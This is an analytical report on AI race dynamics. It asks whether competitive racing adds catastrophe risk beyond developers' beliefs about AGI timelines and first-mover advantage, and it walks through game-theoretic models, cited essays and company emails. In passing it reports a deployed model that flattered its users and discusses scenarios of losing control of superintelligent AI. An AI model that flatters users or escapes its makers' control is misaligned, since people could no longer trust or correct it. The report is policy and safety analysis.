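# Does AI race intensity add risk of its own, or does it follow from beliefs about timelines and advantage?

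## Race intensity, the beliefs behind it, and three meanings of "independent"

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build very powerful artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. Commentators mostly mean competition among companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and between the United States and China. The idea of a race also appears in official US documents. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*.

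Many researchers think racing makes AI development more dangerous. A developer that fears coming second may test its systems less, guard them poorly or reject rules that would slow everyone down. Developers may race because they think that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first will dominate the rest. If those beliefs explain both the racing and the carelessness, stopping the race would leave much of the danger in place. But if the race does harm of its own, correcting the beliefs may not be enough. Governments and companies trying to reduce the danger need to know which is closer to the truth.

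### Race intensity is not speed

There is no agreed definition of an AI race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, does not impose one on its contributors, and it cites an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing by motive: an actor races if the goal of reaching AGI faster than others mainly drives its decisions about AI. This definition works well for debating whether a state ought to race, but less well for a company with mixed motives. It also only sorts actors into racing or not racing, when the interesting question is how intensely they race.

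Race intensity is how much faster a developer moves, or how much more risk it accepts, because it has rivals. The baseline is how the same developer would act, with the same staff, money and expectations about the technology, if nobody else were building anything similar. For example, if a company would test a new model for twelve weeks if it were alone, but tests for five because a competitor is about to launch, its race intensity on this one measure is seven weeks of lost testing. A second company that tests for four weeks whether or not it has competitors has a race intensity of zero, even though it is hastier than the first.

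A developer without rivals could still have reasons to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several arguments that people give for racing, and two of them would apply to such a developer. One is that AGI might cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so it is better to have it sooner. The other is that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their users and designers intend, may need more capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants.

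Figures on testing show how hard it is to separate the two. In his essay for the RAND collection, Miles Brundage observes that AI companies' own documents in 2025 described outside testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held finished models back for many months. He grants that some of the change reflects improvements in safety teams' work. But if that were the whole explanation, he argues, companies would be fixing more of the known or easily discovered faults before release, and instead OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. This is a reasonable argument that greater efficiency does not fully explain the shorter testing, but it does not show that competition explains the rest, since an impatient company with no rivals could also shorten its testing.

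Under this definition, the number could also be zero or negative. Economists have found that competition speeds up innovation in some conditions and slows it in others, so whether rivals make AI developers faster, and by how much, is an empirical question.

### The beliefs and the five risky choices

Two kinds of belief may cause racing, and this report calls them upstream beliefs. One is a timeline belief, an estimate of how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Informed people's estimates differ widely. In the same 2025 RAND collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

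An advantage belief is the belief that arriving first brings a lasting lead. Its military version is the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. Its commercial version is the winner-take-all market, in which the first company to reach the key capabilities collects most of the reward. President Trump put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts the military version, arguing that even AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. But a belief can shape behaviour even if it is false. Karl Mueller argues later in the same collection that if leaders fear a rival is about to gain the means of a disarming first strike, they may attack to prevent it,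 even if those means are a technical fantasy.

A risk belief is an estimate of how likely fast development is to end in catastrophe. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. An estimate that high gives a developer reason to slow down, but the developer may not do so if it thinks losing would be worse. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

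Finally, a higher-order belief is a belief about what a rival believes or intends, such as "China is racing." A developer that thought it had no rival would have nobody to race against, so if belief in a racing rival counted as upstream, practically every race would follow from upstream beliefs, and the definition would settle this report's question. Upstream beliefs therefore include only beliefs about timing and the advantage of being first. Higher-order beliefs are a separate category, as one of the ways racing might sustain itself.

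On the other side of the causal chain stand the risky choices. Five of them make the question concrete:

- Shorter testing before release.
- Early use of models to automate AI research, that is, handing researchers' work to AI systems before anyone can reliably check or control what those systems do. The attraction is that better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI, so a developer that starts early might pull away from the field.
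- Weak security. RAND's own experts, whom Brundage cites, found frontier companies to be years away from reliable defence against sophisticated state attackers. A thief may be less careful with a stolen model than its maker was.
- Secrecy about capabilities, which leaves outsiders unable to judge the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote it.
- Refusal of joint limits, even limits that would bind rivals too.

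None of these proves there is a race. Security is weak partly because defending against a determined state is very difficult, and companies kept trade secrets long before anyone talked about AGI.

### Three positions

On one view, racing follows from beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, control of it brings a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or is likely to. If AGI were half a century further off, or the advantage much smaller, most of the reason to hurry would disappear. Formal race models similarly derive racing from what each player expects to gain. Someone who holds this view will work on better forecasts and on arguing that a lead in AI would not last, and will expect racing to subside as the beliefs weaken.

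Others think racing has effects of its own, because a rival's move changes what is prudent or profitable for a developer even if the developer's opinion of the technology stays the same. Brundage notes that the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. A company could act on such a clause without revising its forecasts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players in a laboratory game with a fixed prize and fixed rules were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had. This finding came from an exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. International relations scholars call this pattern of mutual reaction the security dilemma. One state arms for its own protection, a second cannot tell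 defence from attack and arms in reply, and the first takes the reply as confirmation of its fears, so the race could continue after its original cause is gone.

A third group holds that beliefs and racing reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They trace the story of a two-country race largely to American sources, including technology companies that lobby on the subject. But they add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. A false belief would then have become true because it spread, and whether the belief or the race came first would matter less than where to interrupt the cycle.

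### Common causes, mediators and interventions

These positions are claims about which of four causal links exist and how strong they are:

- upstream beliefs → race intensity
- race intensity → risky choices
- upstream beliefs → risky choices, directly
- race intensity → upstream beliefs, at a later time

The last arrow needs its qualification, because causes come before their effects. Today's racing can change only tomorrow's beliefs.

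Three ideas from the philosophy and statistics of causation help in reading the diagram. The first is a common cause, which is one factor that makes several outcomes more likely, so that they tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Hans Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre company. The leading man falls ill on 17 nights in 100, and so does the leading lady. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3 nights in 100. The actual figure is about 7, because they eat at the same restaurants and the food is sometimes bad. Once we know whether the food was bad, the leading man's illness gives no further information about the leading lady's. Reichenbach says that the food "screens off" one illness from the other.

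The diagram has two possible common causes, racing and beliefs. Racing may lead to all five risky choices, which would explain why a company that cuts testing also neglects security. Beliefs may lead to both racing and the risky choices, which would explain why racing and recklessness occur together even if neither causes the other.

A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. If strong beliefs make developers careless by making them race, racing is the mediator. Racing is still a real cause of the carelessness, even though the beliefs caused the racing, just as a bullet does damage even though somebody had to pull the trigger. If the whole effect of the beliefs passes through racing, then ending the race would make the beliefs harmless, even if developers still held them just as firmly.

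An intervention changes one factor and affects the rest of the system only through that change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such a change "surgical" and uses a barometer to show why it is needed. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, but turning the dial back to "fair" won't prevent the storm. Racing could be like the barometer, a reliable sign of risky choices without affecting them, or like the air pressure, a cause of them, and observation alone will often not show which.

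Real policies rarely change only one thing. Suppose two governments sign a treaty that ends a race, and the negotiations also convince both that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. If testing then becomes more thorough, the treaty caused the improvement, but the end of the race may not have, since the governments' new beliefs about risk could explain it.

### Three meanings of "independent"

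When someone claims that racing is an independent source of risk, the word can mean at least three things.

"Independent" can mean that knowing how hard a developer is racing helps an observer predict its choices, even if the observer already knows how strong the developer's upstream beliefs are. This claim is fairly weak, because racing could predict short tests without causing them. A reckless chief executive, for example, might cause both.

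"Independent" can also mean that racing itself affects choices, so that if an intervention changed the racing while beliefs stayed fixed, the choices would change. Anyone who proposes a treaty, a shared speed limit or a pause is relying on this effect. Racing can have it even if racing comes entirely from beliefs.

"Independent" can also mean that developers keep racing even after they no longer hold the beliefs behind the race, out of habit or because they still fear each other. This is a claim about what keeps a race going, and it leaves open how much harm the race does.

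Racing can be independent of beliefs in one sense but not in another. A race that stopped as soon as the beliefs behind it collapsed might still have done enormous damage by then, so it would have had an effect without persisting. A race might also persist after those beliefs were gone, but only as a harmless contest for prestige. And if beliefs completely determined racing, knowing about the racing would add nothing to the predictions of anyone who already knew the beliefs, yet ending the race could still make developers much safer. People who say that racing is only a product of beliefs are usually denying persistence, while their opponents are often asserting an effect, so both can be right.

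*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, uses "independent" in a further sense. It classes race dynamics among risk amplifiers that operate independently of any specific AI capability or failure mode, meaning that racing would make many different kinds of accident more likely. Racing can be independent in this sense and still depend on beliefs, and the same passage links the pressure to race with cases in which speed brings a decisive advantage.

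### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much these distinctions matter. All its numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not based on any real developer.

Suppose a developer's upstream beliefs are strong with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise. It races with probability 0.9 if its beliefs are strong and 0.3 if they are weak. It may also make two risky choices, say shorter testing and weak security, each with probability 0.7 if it races and 0.2 if not. Beliefs affect these choices only through racing, and once we know whether the developer races, knowing one choice doesn't change the probability of the other.

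The probability of racing is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the probability of each risky choice is 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.53. The probability of both choices together is 0.66 × 0.7² + 0.34 × 0.2² = 0.337. Multiplying 0.53 by 0.53 gives 0.281, which is too low because the choices share a cause, as the actors' illnesses do, and so tend to occur together. The error grows with more choices. If all five risky choices behaved like this, the chance of seeing all of them in one developer would be 0.11, but multiplication would give 0.04.

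We can't be certain from clustering alone that racing explains a particular developer's risky choices. In this example, a developer that makes both risky choices is racing with probability 0.96, so 4% of such developers are careless for other reasons.

An intervention that makes the beliefs weak lowers the probability of racing to 0.3 and the probability of each risky choice to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. An intervention that ends the race but leaves the beliefs alone lowers the probability of each risky choice to 0.20. Ending the race works better in this example because the beliefs increase risk only by causing racing, and some developers with weak beliefs race anyway.

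Now suppose that beliefs also affect the risky choices directly. A developer convinced that AGI is near and enormously valuable might cut its tests to bring the benefits forward, without considering its rivals. Suppose each risky choice has probability 0.8 when the developer races and has strong beliefs, 0.5 when only one of the two is true, and 0.2 when neither is. The probabilities of strong beliefs and of racing are unchanged. Each risky choice then starts with probability 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.578. Weakening the beliefs lowers this to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29, while ending the race lowers it only to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, so weakening the beliefs is now the better remedy instead of ending the race.

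| Probability of each risky choice | Beliefs act only through racing | Beliefs also act directly |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.53 | 0.578 |
| Beliefs weakened | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Race ended | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The starting points, 0.53 and 0.578, are so close that it would be very hard to tell the two worlds apart just by counting how often developers take risks, which someone would need to do before choosing a remedy.

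Comparing developers that race with developers that do not would mislead in one of the two worlds. Where beliefs act only through racing, the comparison is accurate. Developers that race take each risk with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.2, the same difference that an intervention on racing would make. Where beliefs also act directly, the probabilities are 0.745 and 0.253, a gap of 0.49. But forcing every developer to race would give 0.68, and stopping them all would give 0.38, so the effect of racing is 0.30. The rest of the gap exists because the developers that race are mostly the ones with strong beliefs.

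The table favors ending the race, because "race ended" means that no developer races at all, while "beliefs weakened" leaves a good deal of racing in place. Few treaties work perfectly, and in the world where beliefs act only through racing, an agreement that halved the probability of racing, from 0.66 to 0.33, would lower the probability of each risky choice to 0.365, slightly higher than weakening the beliefs would. The calculation also doesn't model change over time. It treats a developer that has just lost its strong beliefs like one that never had them, so it can represent the persistence of racing only crudely, through the 0.3 probability that a developer with weak beliefs races. It also omits the effect of racing on beliefs.

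### Counting the same thing twice

Finally, suppose that beliefs fully determined racing, so that every developer with strong beliefs raced and no others did. The probabilities for the choices are still 0.7 with racing and 0.2 without. An observer would then find strong beliefs and racing in exactly the same developers, and any estimate that treated the two as separate facts would be wrong.

The direction of the error depends on how race intensity is used. An argument might have three premises, which are that beliefs are strong (0.6), that developers race (0.6), and that racing developers make a given risky choice (0.7). Their product is 0.25. But if racing is certain given strong beliefs, the second number should be 1 and the product 0.42, so the superfluous premise makes the danger look smaller. Carlsmith warns of this problem in his own many-step argument about AI. It is hard to imagine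 fully that the earlier premises are true, so the later ones may look less correlated with them than they are. An author reluctant to assign very high probabilities will also get a lower total simply by adding steps. He also warns that using very few premises can make it hard to see how many things have to be true at once.

The same duplication makes the danger look larger when beliefs and racing are both used as evidence. A forecaster in this example starts with a probability of 0.5 for the risky choice and correctly moves to 0.7 on learning that the developer has strong beliefs. If the forecaster then learns that the developer is racing and treats this as new evidence of equal weight, the estimate rises to 0.84, even though the news adds no evidence. Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness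 Model* (2026), a study of how to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, uses this example in a footnote to explain a weakness of its own method, which treats many related indicators as independent to keep the calculation manageable.

The duplication is an error in the estimate and doesn't affect whether the race does harm. Even if beliefs fully determine racing, an intervention that ended the race would lower the probability of each risky choice from 0.5 to 0.2. Weakening the beliefs would have the same effect.

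Real cases presumably lie between a perfect copy and an unrelated fact, so estimates should use conditional probabilities. With the original numbers, an estimate that already assumes strong beliefs should use 0.9, the probability of racing given those beliefs, rather than the overall 0.66.

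## How beliefs about timing and the prize lead developers to race

Some of the people who founded AI companies or urged governments to race have said they did so because of what they believed about the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind." He expects automated researchers to squeeze decades of military progress into a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's lost 292 soldiers and killed tens of thousands. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems improve quickly. He therefore wants the United States to win, and he calls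 the hope of a safety treaty fanciful because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by breaking the treaty first.

OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly in private. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains this email and others. In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of Google's laboratory DeepMind building "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he asked his colleagues for a high sense of urgency. His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever later recalled his fear that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails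 reveal a long history of mistrust*. These beliefs affected spending. Before OpenAI's launch Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He also insisted that the company raise billions to be relevant compared with Google, Metz and Ghaffary (2024) report in *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*.

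Anthropic expressed a commercial version of this belief to investors in 2023, when it predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." TechCrunch obtained the deck, and AIwire (2023) quoted it.

The deck is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed, because it was meant to raise $300 million and investors like to hear that a market will have few winners. Aschenbrenner was trying to persuade the public. The emails are better evidence because their writers weren't addressing an audience, although the two sides of a lawsuit influenced which ones became public. They also show that Altman and Musk cared about who would win the prize as well as how large it was, and the two might have hurried less if a laboratory they trusted had been in the lead.

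### The advantage belief

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

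Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety below the leader's by at least the gap in capability. If the leader's safety is s, the second team could win with a safety of about s minus the gap, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. By staying behind it would get s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worth it if s is at most the gap divided by e, so the leader can be that safe without being overtaken, but no safer. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. If the technology stays the same but the enmity is halved, the probability falls to 60%, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader takes every precaution.

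Enmity is close to the belief about advantage, but it combines the size of the prize with how much the loser objects to the winner. Armstrong and his co-authors cap enmity, e, at 1, so a disaster is never better than a rival's victory, but it also can't be much worse than the worst defeat.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be far worse than defeat. In their model two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and four quantities determine what they do:

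- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, with 0 meaning parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses to a safe winner receives 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. At C = 5 it is five times as bad as the win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, makes a lead less reliable. The authors describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it, so σ really measures how much luck decides who does.

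In this model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. The authors chose that figure in light of surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses faces no such risk and can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to slow, fully careful development than to a halt.

If its rival pauses, a state benefits from racing only when the gain from a higher chance of winning exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe. At parity, with σ = 0.1, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, a gain of 0.32 × W. It also brings a 15% risk of catastrophe in the 82% of cases in which the state wins. Each catastrophe replaces a prize of 1 with a loss of C, so the expected loss is 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C). If the winner takes everything, the gain and the expected loss are equal when C is about 1.6. Above that value, a mutual pause is stable, meaning that neither state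 can do better by changing only its own choice.

If W is 0.7, racing offers less gain for the same risk, and the break-even C falls to about 0.8. A government that considers a catastrophe as bad as a win is good (C = 1) would then keep the pause, though it would break it in the winner-take-all case. If W is below about 0.39, the pause is stable even at C = 0, because the chance of ruining its own victory is enough to deter a state from racing.

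A state has much less reason to pause if its rival races. If it pauses anyway, its chance of winning drops to 18%, and most of the danger remains because the racing rival will probably win. At parity with W = 1, a state pauses alone only if C is at least 8.9. These thresholds produce four possible "worlds". In *harmony* the danger is so great that both states pause. In *preemption* both race, and no other outcome is stable. In *trust* a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. The states prefer the pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In *subversion* the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

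The paper's formulas give the following results for W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Cost of lost control | No gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption |
| C = 2 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
| C = 5 | Trust | Harmony | Harmony |

Reducing W to 0.7 changes the middle cell from preemption to trust. More luck also makes a mutual pause easier to keep stable. At parity, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the C needed for stability from 1.6 to about 0.8, because racing then raises a developer's chance of winning only to 68%.

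### The timeline belief

Neither of these models includes a timeline. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, included one by varying the number of development steps left before somebody achieves AI supremacy. They simulated a population of 100 developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of those who do well. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers who ignore safety work 1.5 times as fast. Each step brings in 4 units of income, and the first to finish wins 10,000.

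The prize is worth 100 units per step if 100 steps remain, which is far more than the income, but only 0.01 per step if a million remain, which hardly matters. In the short race, with a 75% chance that ignoring safety ends in disaster, 81% of the population ignores it. In the long race, the figure is between 13% and 20%, depending on how often monitors catch unsafe work. Copying a rival's last move works well in the long race because a developer loses little by falling behind for one step, but in the short race the unsafe developer gains a lead that the copier can't make up.

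The paper also shows when haste harms the developers themselves. If an unsafe developer is s times as fast as a safe one, the population in a short race does better with precautions once the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But safe behaviour spreads only once that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. The 3 comes from how developers divide the prize. An unsafe developer takes all of it from a safe rival and expects half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer expects half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. So between 33% and 78%, developers who copy successful rivals all end up skipping precautions, even though they would all do better if everyone took them.

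The simulated developers have no beliefs about timing. The simulation sets the distance to the prize, and developers respond to it only by imitating each other. Applying the result to real companies requires assuming that they act on how close they think AGI is. Han and colleagues assume this and warn that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and weaken precautions.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, includes beliefs more directly. It models two countries deciding whether to accelerate. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't therefore gains (0.5 −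 x)(A − B) and loses c.

If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, as in the trust world, and mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

In a second version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn returns on ordinary progress until it does. Abraham and her co-authors conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. For example, if A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10, accelerating gains 16 before subtracting c and 6 after. If AGI doesn't arrive that round, a country might instead earn 1 unit more at normal speed than by accelerating. With a 10% chance of AGI in a round, the expected gain from accelerating is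 0.6 and the expected extra income from normal speed is 0.9, so restraint is stable. At 50%, the figures are 3 and 0.5, and the countries race.

However, the same formula can give the opposite result. If coming second is worth 60 instead of 20, accelerating gains only 8 and still loses 10, so the prospect of AGI becomes a reason for restraint. Suppose accelerating also earns 1 extra unit in each round that AGI doesn't arrive, perhaps because products reach the market sooner. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, the expected loss from AGI is 0.2 and the expected extra income is 0.9, so the country accelerates. With a 50% chance, the loss is 1 and the income is 0.5, so it holds back. A shorter timeline gives more weight to whatever a developer expects from AGI, so it encourages racing if the developer mainly expects a prize and caution if it mainly expects a catastrophe.

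### Close races and large leads

Close races are usually the most dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams of equal and publicly known capability take no precautions if there is any enmity between them, whereas a team that trails by more than the level of enmity has nothing to gain by competing. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability and 67% if both teams know both. The risk is lower without this information because the teams can't tell when they are in a close race.

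This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical moment. But it depends on the laggard giving up, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues the laggard often gambles instead. With a gap of 0.2, racing against a frontrunner that pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The frontrunner could raise its chance only from 88% to 97%, so it has much less reason to take the risk. At C = 2, this leads to subversion.

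A small lead can make a pause harder to keep than no lead at all. At C = 2 and a gap of 0.1, the laggard would race even if the frontrunner paused. The frontrunner's chance of winning would then fall from 73% to 38%, so it would race too. Two equal states with the same fears could keep a pause.

The models differ on how laggards behave because they rest on different assumptions about luck and the expense of racing. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, luck plays no part once capabilities are public, so a team that is far behind knows it. In the newer model, a laggard always has some chance, and racing does it no harm unless it wins and then loses control. In the economic literature on patent races, which includes Harris and Vickers (1985), competitors usually pay for their investment, so a laggard has a reason to drop out once its chances are poor. That reasoning probably fits a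 company with impatient investors better than a government that fears for its survival. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects China to respond to being behind by building more computing power and stealing American algorithms, and possibly by taking fewer precautions.

### Do the beliefs argue against racing?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the beliefs behind the race for the sake of argument and try to show that they make racing a mistake. An argument for racing to superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman draw three conclusions from these assumptions:

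- A rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it, or keep up by stealing the results.
- A system powerful enough to defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. And they would be more likely to lose control, since only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage and this would leave little time to develop safeguards.
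- Whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country as well, so the United States might win the race and lose its democracy.

If so, states face a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the trust world. In the paper's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing is worth 1, and racing alone is worth at most 2, so a state would race only if it expected others to.

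The argument about war is the strongest of the three because it depends on little besides the belief that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. A rival that expects the United States to gain that advantage has a motive to attack even if it thinks superintelligence would be easy to control. The argument about losing control also depends heavily on beliefs about risk, as the paper's example shows. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese domination and loss of control equally bad, so it builds. If it put China's chance at 5%, it would hold back. But a government that put the risk of losing control at only 1% would build in either case.

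Katzke and Futerman would reply that a government which expects a decisive advantage should also expect more danger. Even if they are right, it may not. And a government that agrees with them about the danger may still choose to race. Aschenbrenner expects both extreme safety risks and a decisive advantage, and he concludes that America must get ahead because he doesn't trust any agreement to last.

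A pause also requires both sides to be worried enough about the danger. Take two equal states in the model by Roussel and colleagues, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and suppose that one has a C of 5 and the other a C of 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does, because its C is below 1.6. The more worried state could have kept a pause with an equally worried rival, but it would need a C of 8.9 to pause while the other raced, so it races too. The original model excludes this case by giving both states the same C, and Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries perceive the same benefits and risks. Both papers list differing beliefs as a subject for later work.

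Even shared fear of catastrophe may not stop a race once it is under way, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026). In its model, two players are ready to deploy AGI, and each compares going first with going second. Ruin is equally likely either way and would hurt both players equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, ruin means a loss of 100 for each player, and the winner takes the whole prize. Going first is then better than going second if the prize is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5. But the expected loss from ruin is 20, so deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each player deploys at an expected loss because going second would be worse.

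Doubling the cost of ruin raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so greater danger enlarges the region without discouraging anyone. Sharing the prize can eliminate the region, as it does when the follower receives 40% and ruin costs 100, because both limits are then 62.5. Fear can encourage deployment if a player trusts itself more than its rival. A player that rates its own AGI as 80% likely to be safe and its rival's as 60% gains a "saviour premium" of 0.2 × 100 = 20 from going first. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

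Ruin cancels out here because Tan compares only leading with following and assumes that someone will deploy either way. If waiting might persuade the rival to wait too, or give either side time to make its system safer, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The RAND model contains the same effect, although Tan presents the RAND report as a contrast because it covers the choice before a race begins. Once one country accelerates, the other incurs c whatever it does and has no reason left to hold back. In both models, the prospect of catastrophe stops deterring a side that is sure its rival will go ahead.

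### Which beliefs are enough

A developer that expects AGI soon and a large, lasting advantage for the winner will race if it isn't very afraid of losing control, because it expects to do better by racing whether or not its rival holds back. If it is sure that the rival is going ahead, it may race no matter how much it fears losing control.

Believing that AGI is near, or that the first to build it wins a large prize, is not enough by itself to make a developer race. A developer that expects AGI next year but sees no advantage in arriving first gains nothing by beating its rivals, although it may hurry for other reasons. If the prize is large but decades away, today's income matters more, and developers still have time to respond to each other's precautions.

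Beliefs about timing and advantage don't determine whether states race when AGI is near, the prize is large and both sides are very afraid. Two pairs of states could agree completely about the date, the prize and the danger, and one pair could race while the other paused. The pairs might differ only in what each state expected its rival to do, which is a higher-order belief. Beliefs about timing and advantage can therefore be necessary for a race without being sufficient for one. A government could then stop racing without changing its mind about AGI if it came to expect restraint from the other side.

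## How much risk rivalry adds in a model with and without a contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much danger exists because developers have rivals, and how much would remain if arriving first stopped mattering. Knowing when developers would race doesn't tell us either amount. The paper estimates both by modelling the same race with and without a contest, the part of competition in which arriving earlier raises a developer's chance of winning the prize.

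The model follows three AI labs through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. If every lab uses half its computing power for capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which ruins all three labs even if it happens at only one.

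Slowing down makes the takeoff safer because safety research has more time to produce results. Each extra month reduces the danger still ahead by about 8%, although the labs also spend a month longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction the "value of a month" and measures it in cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of 1% means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of 139%. When labs spend half their computing power on research, the value of a month is 8.3%. It is much lower for labs that are already going slowly, because they have less danger left to remove.

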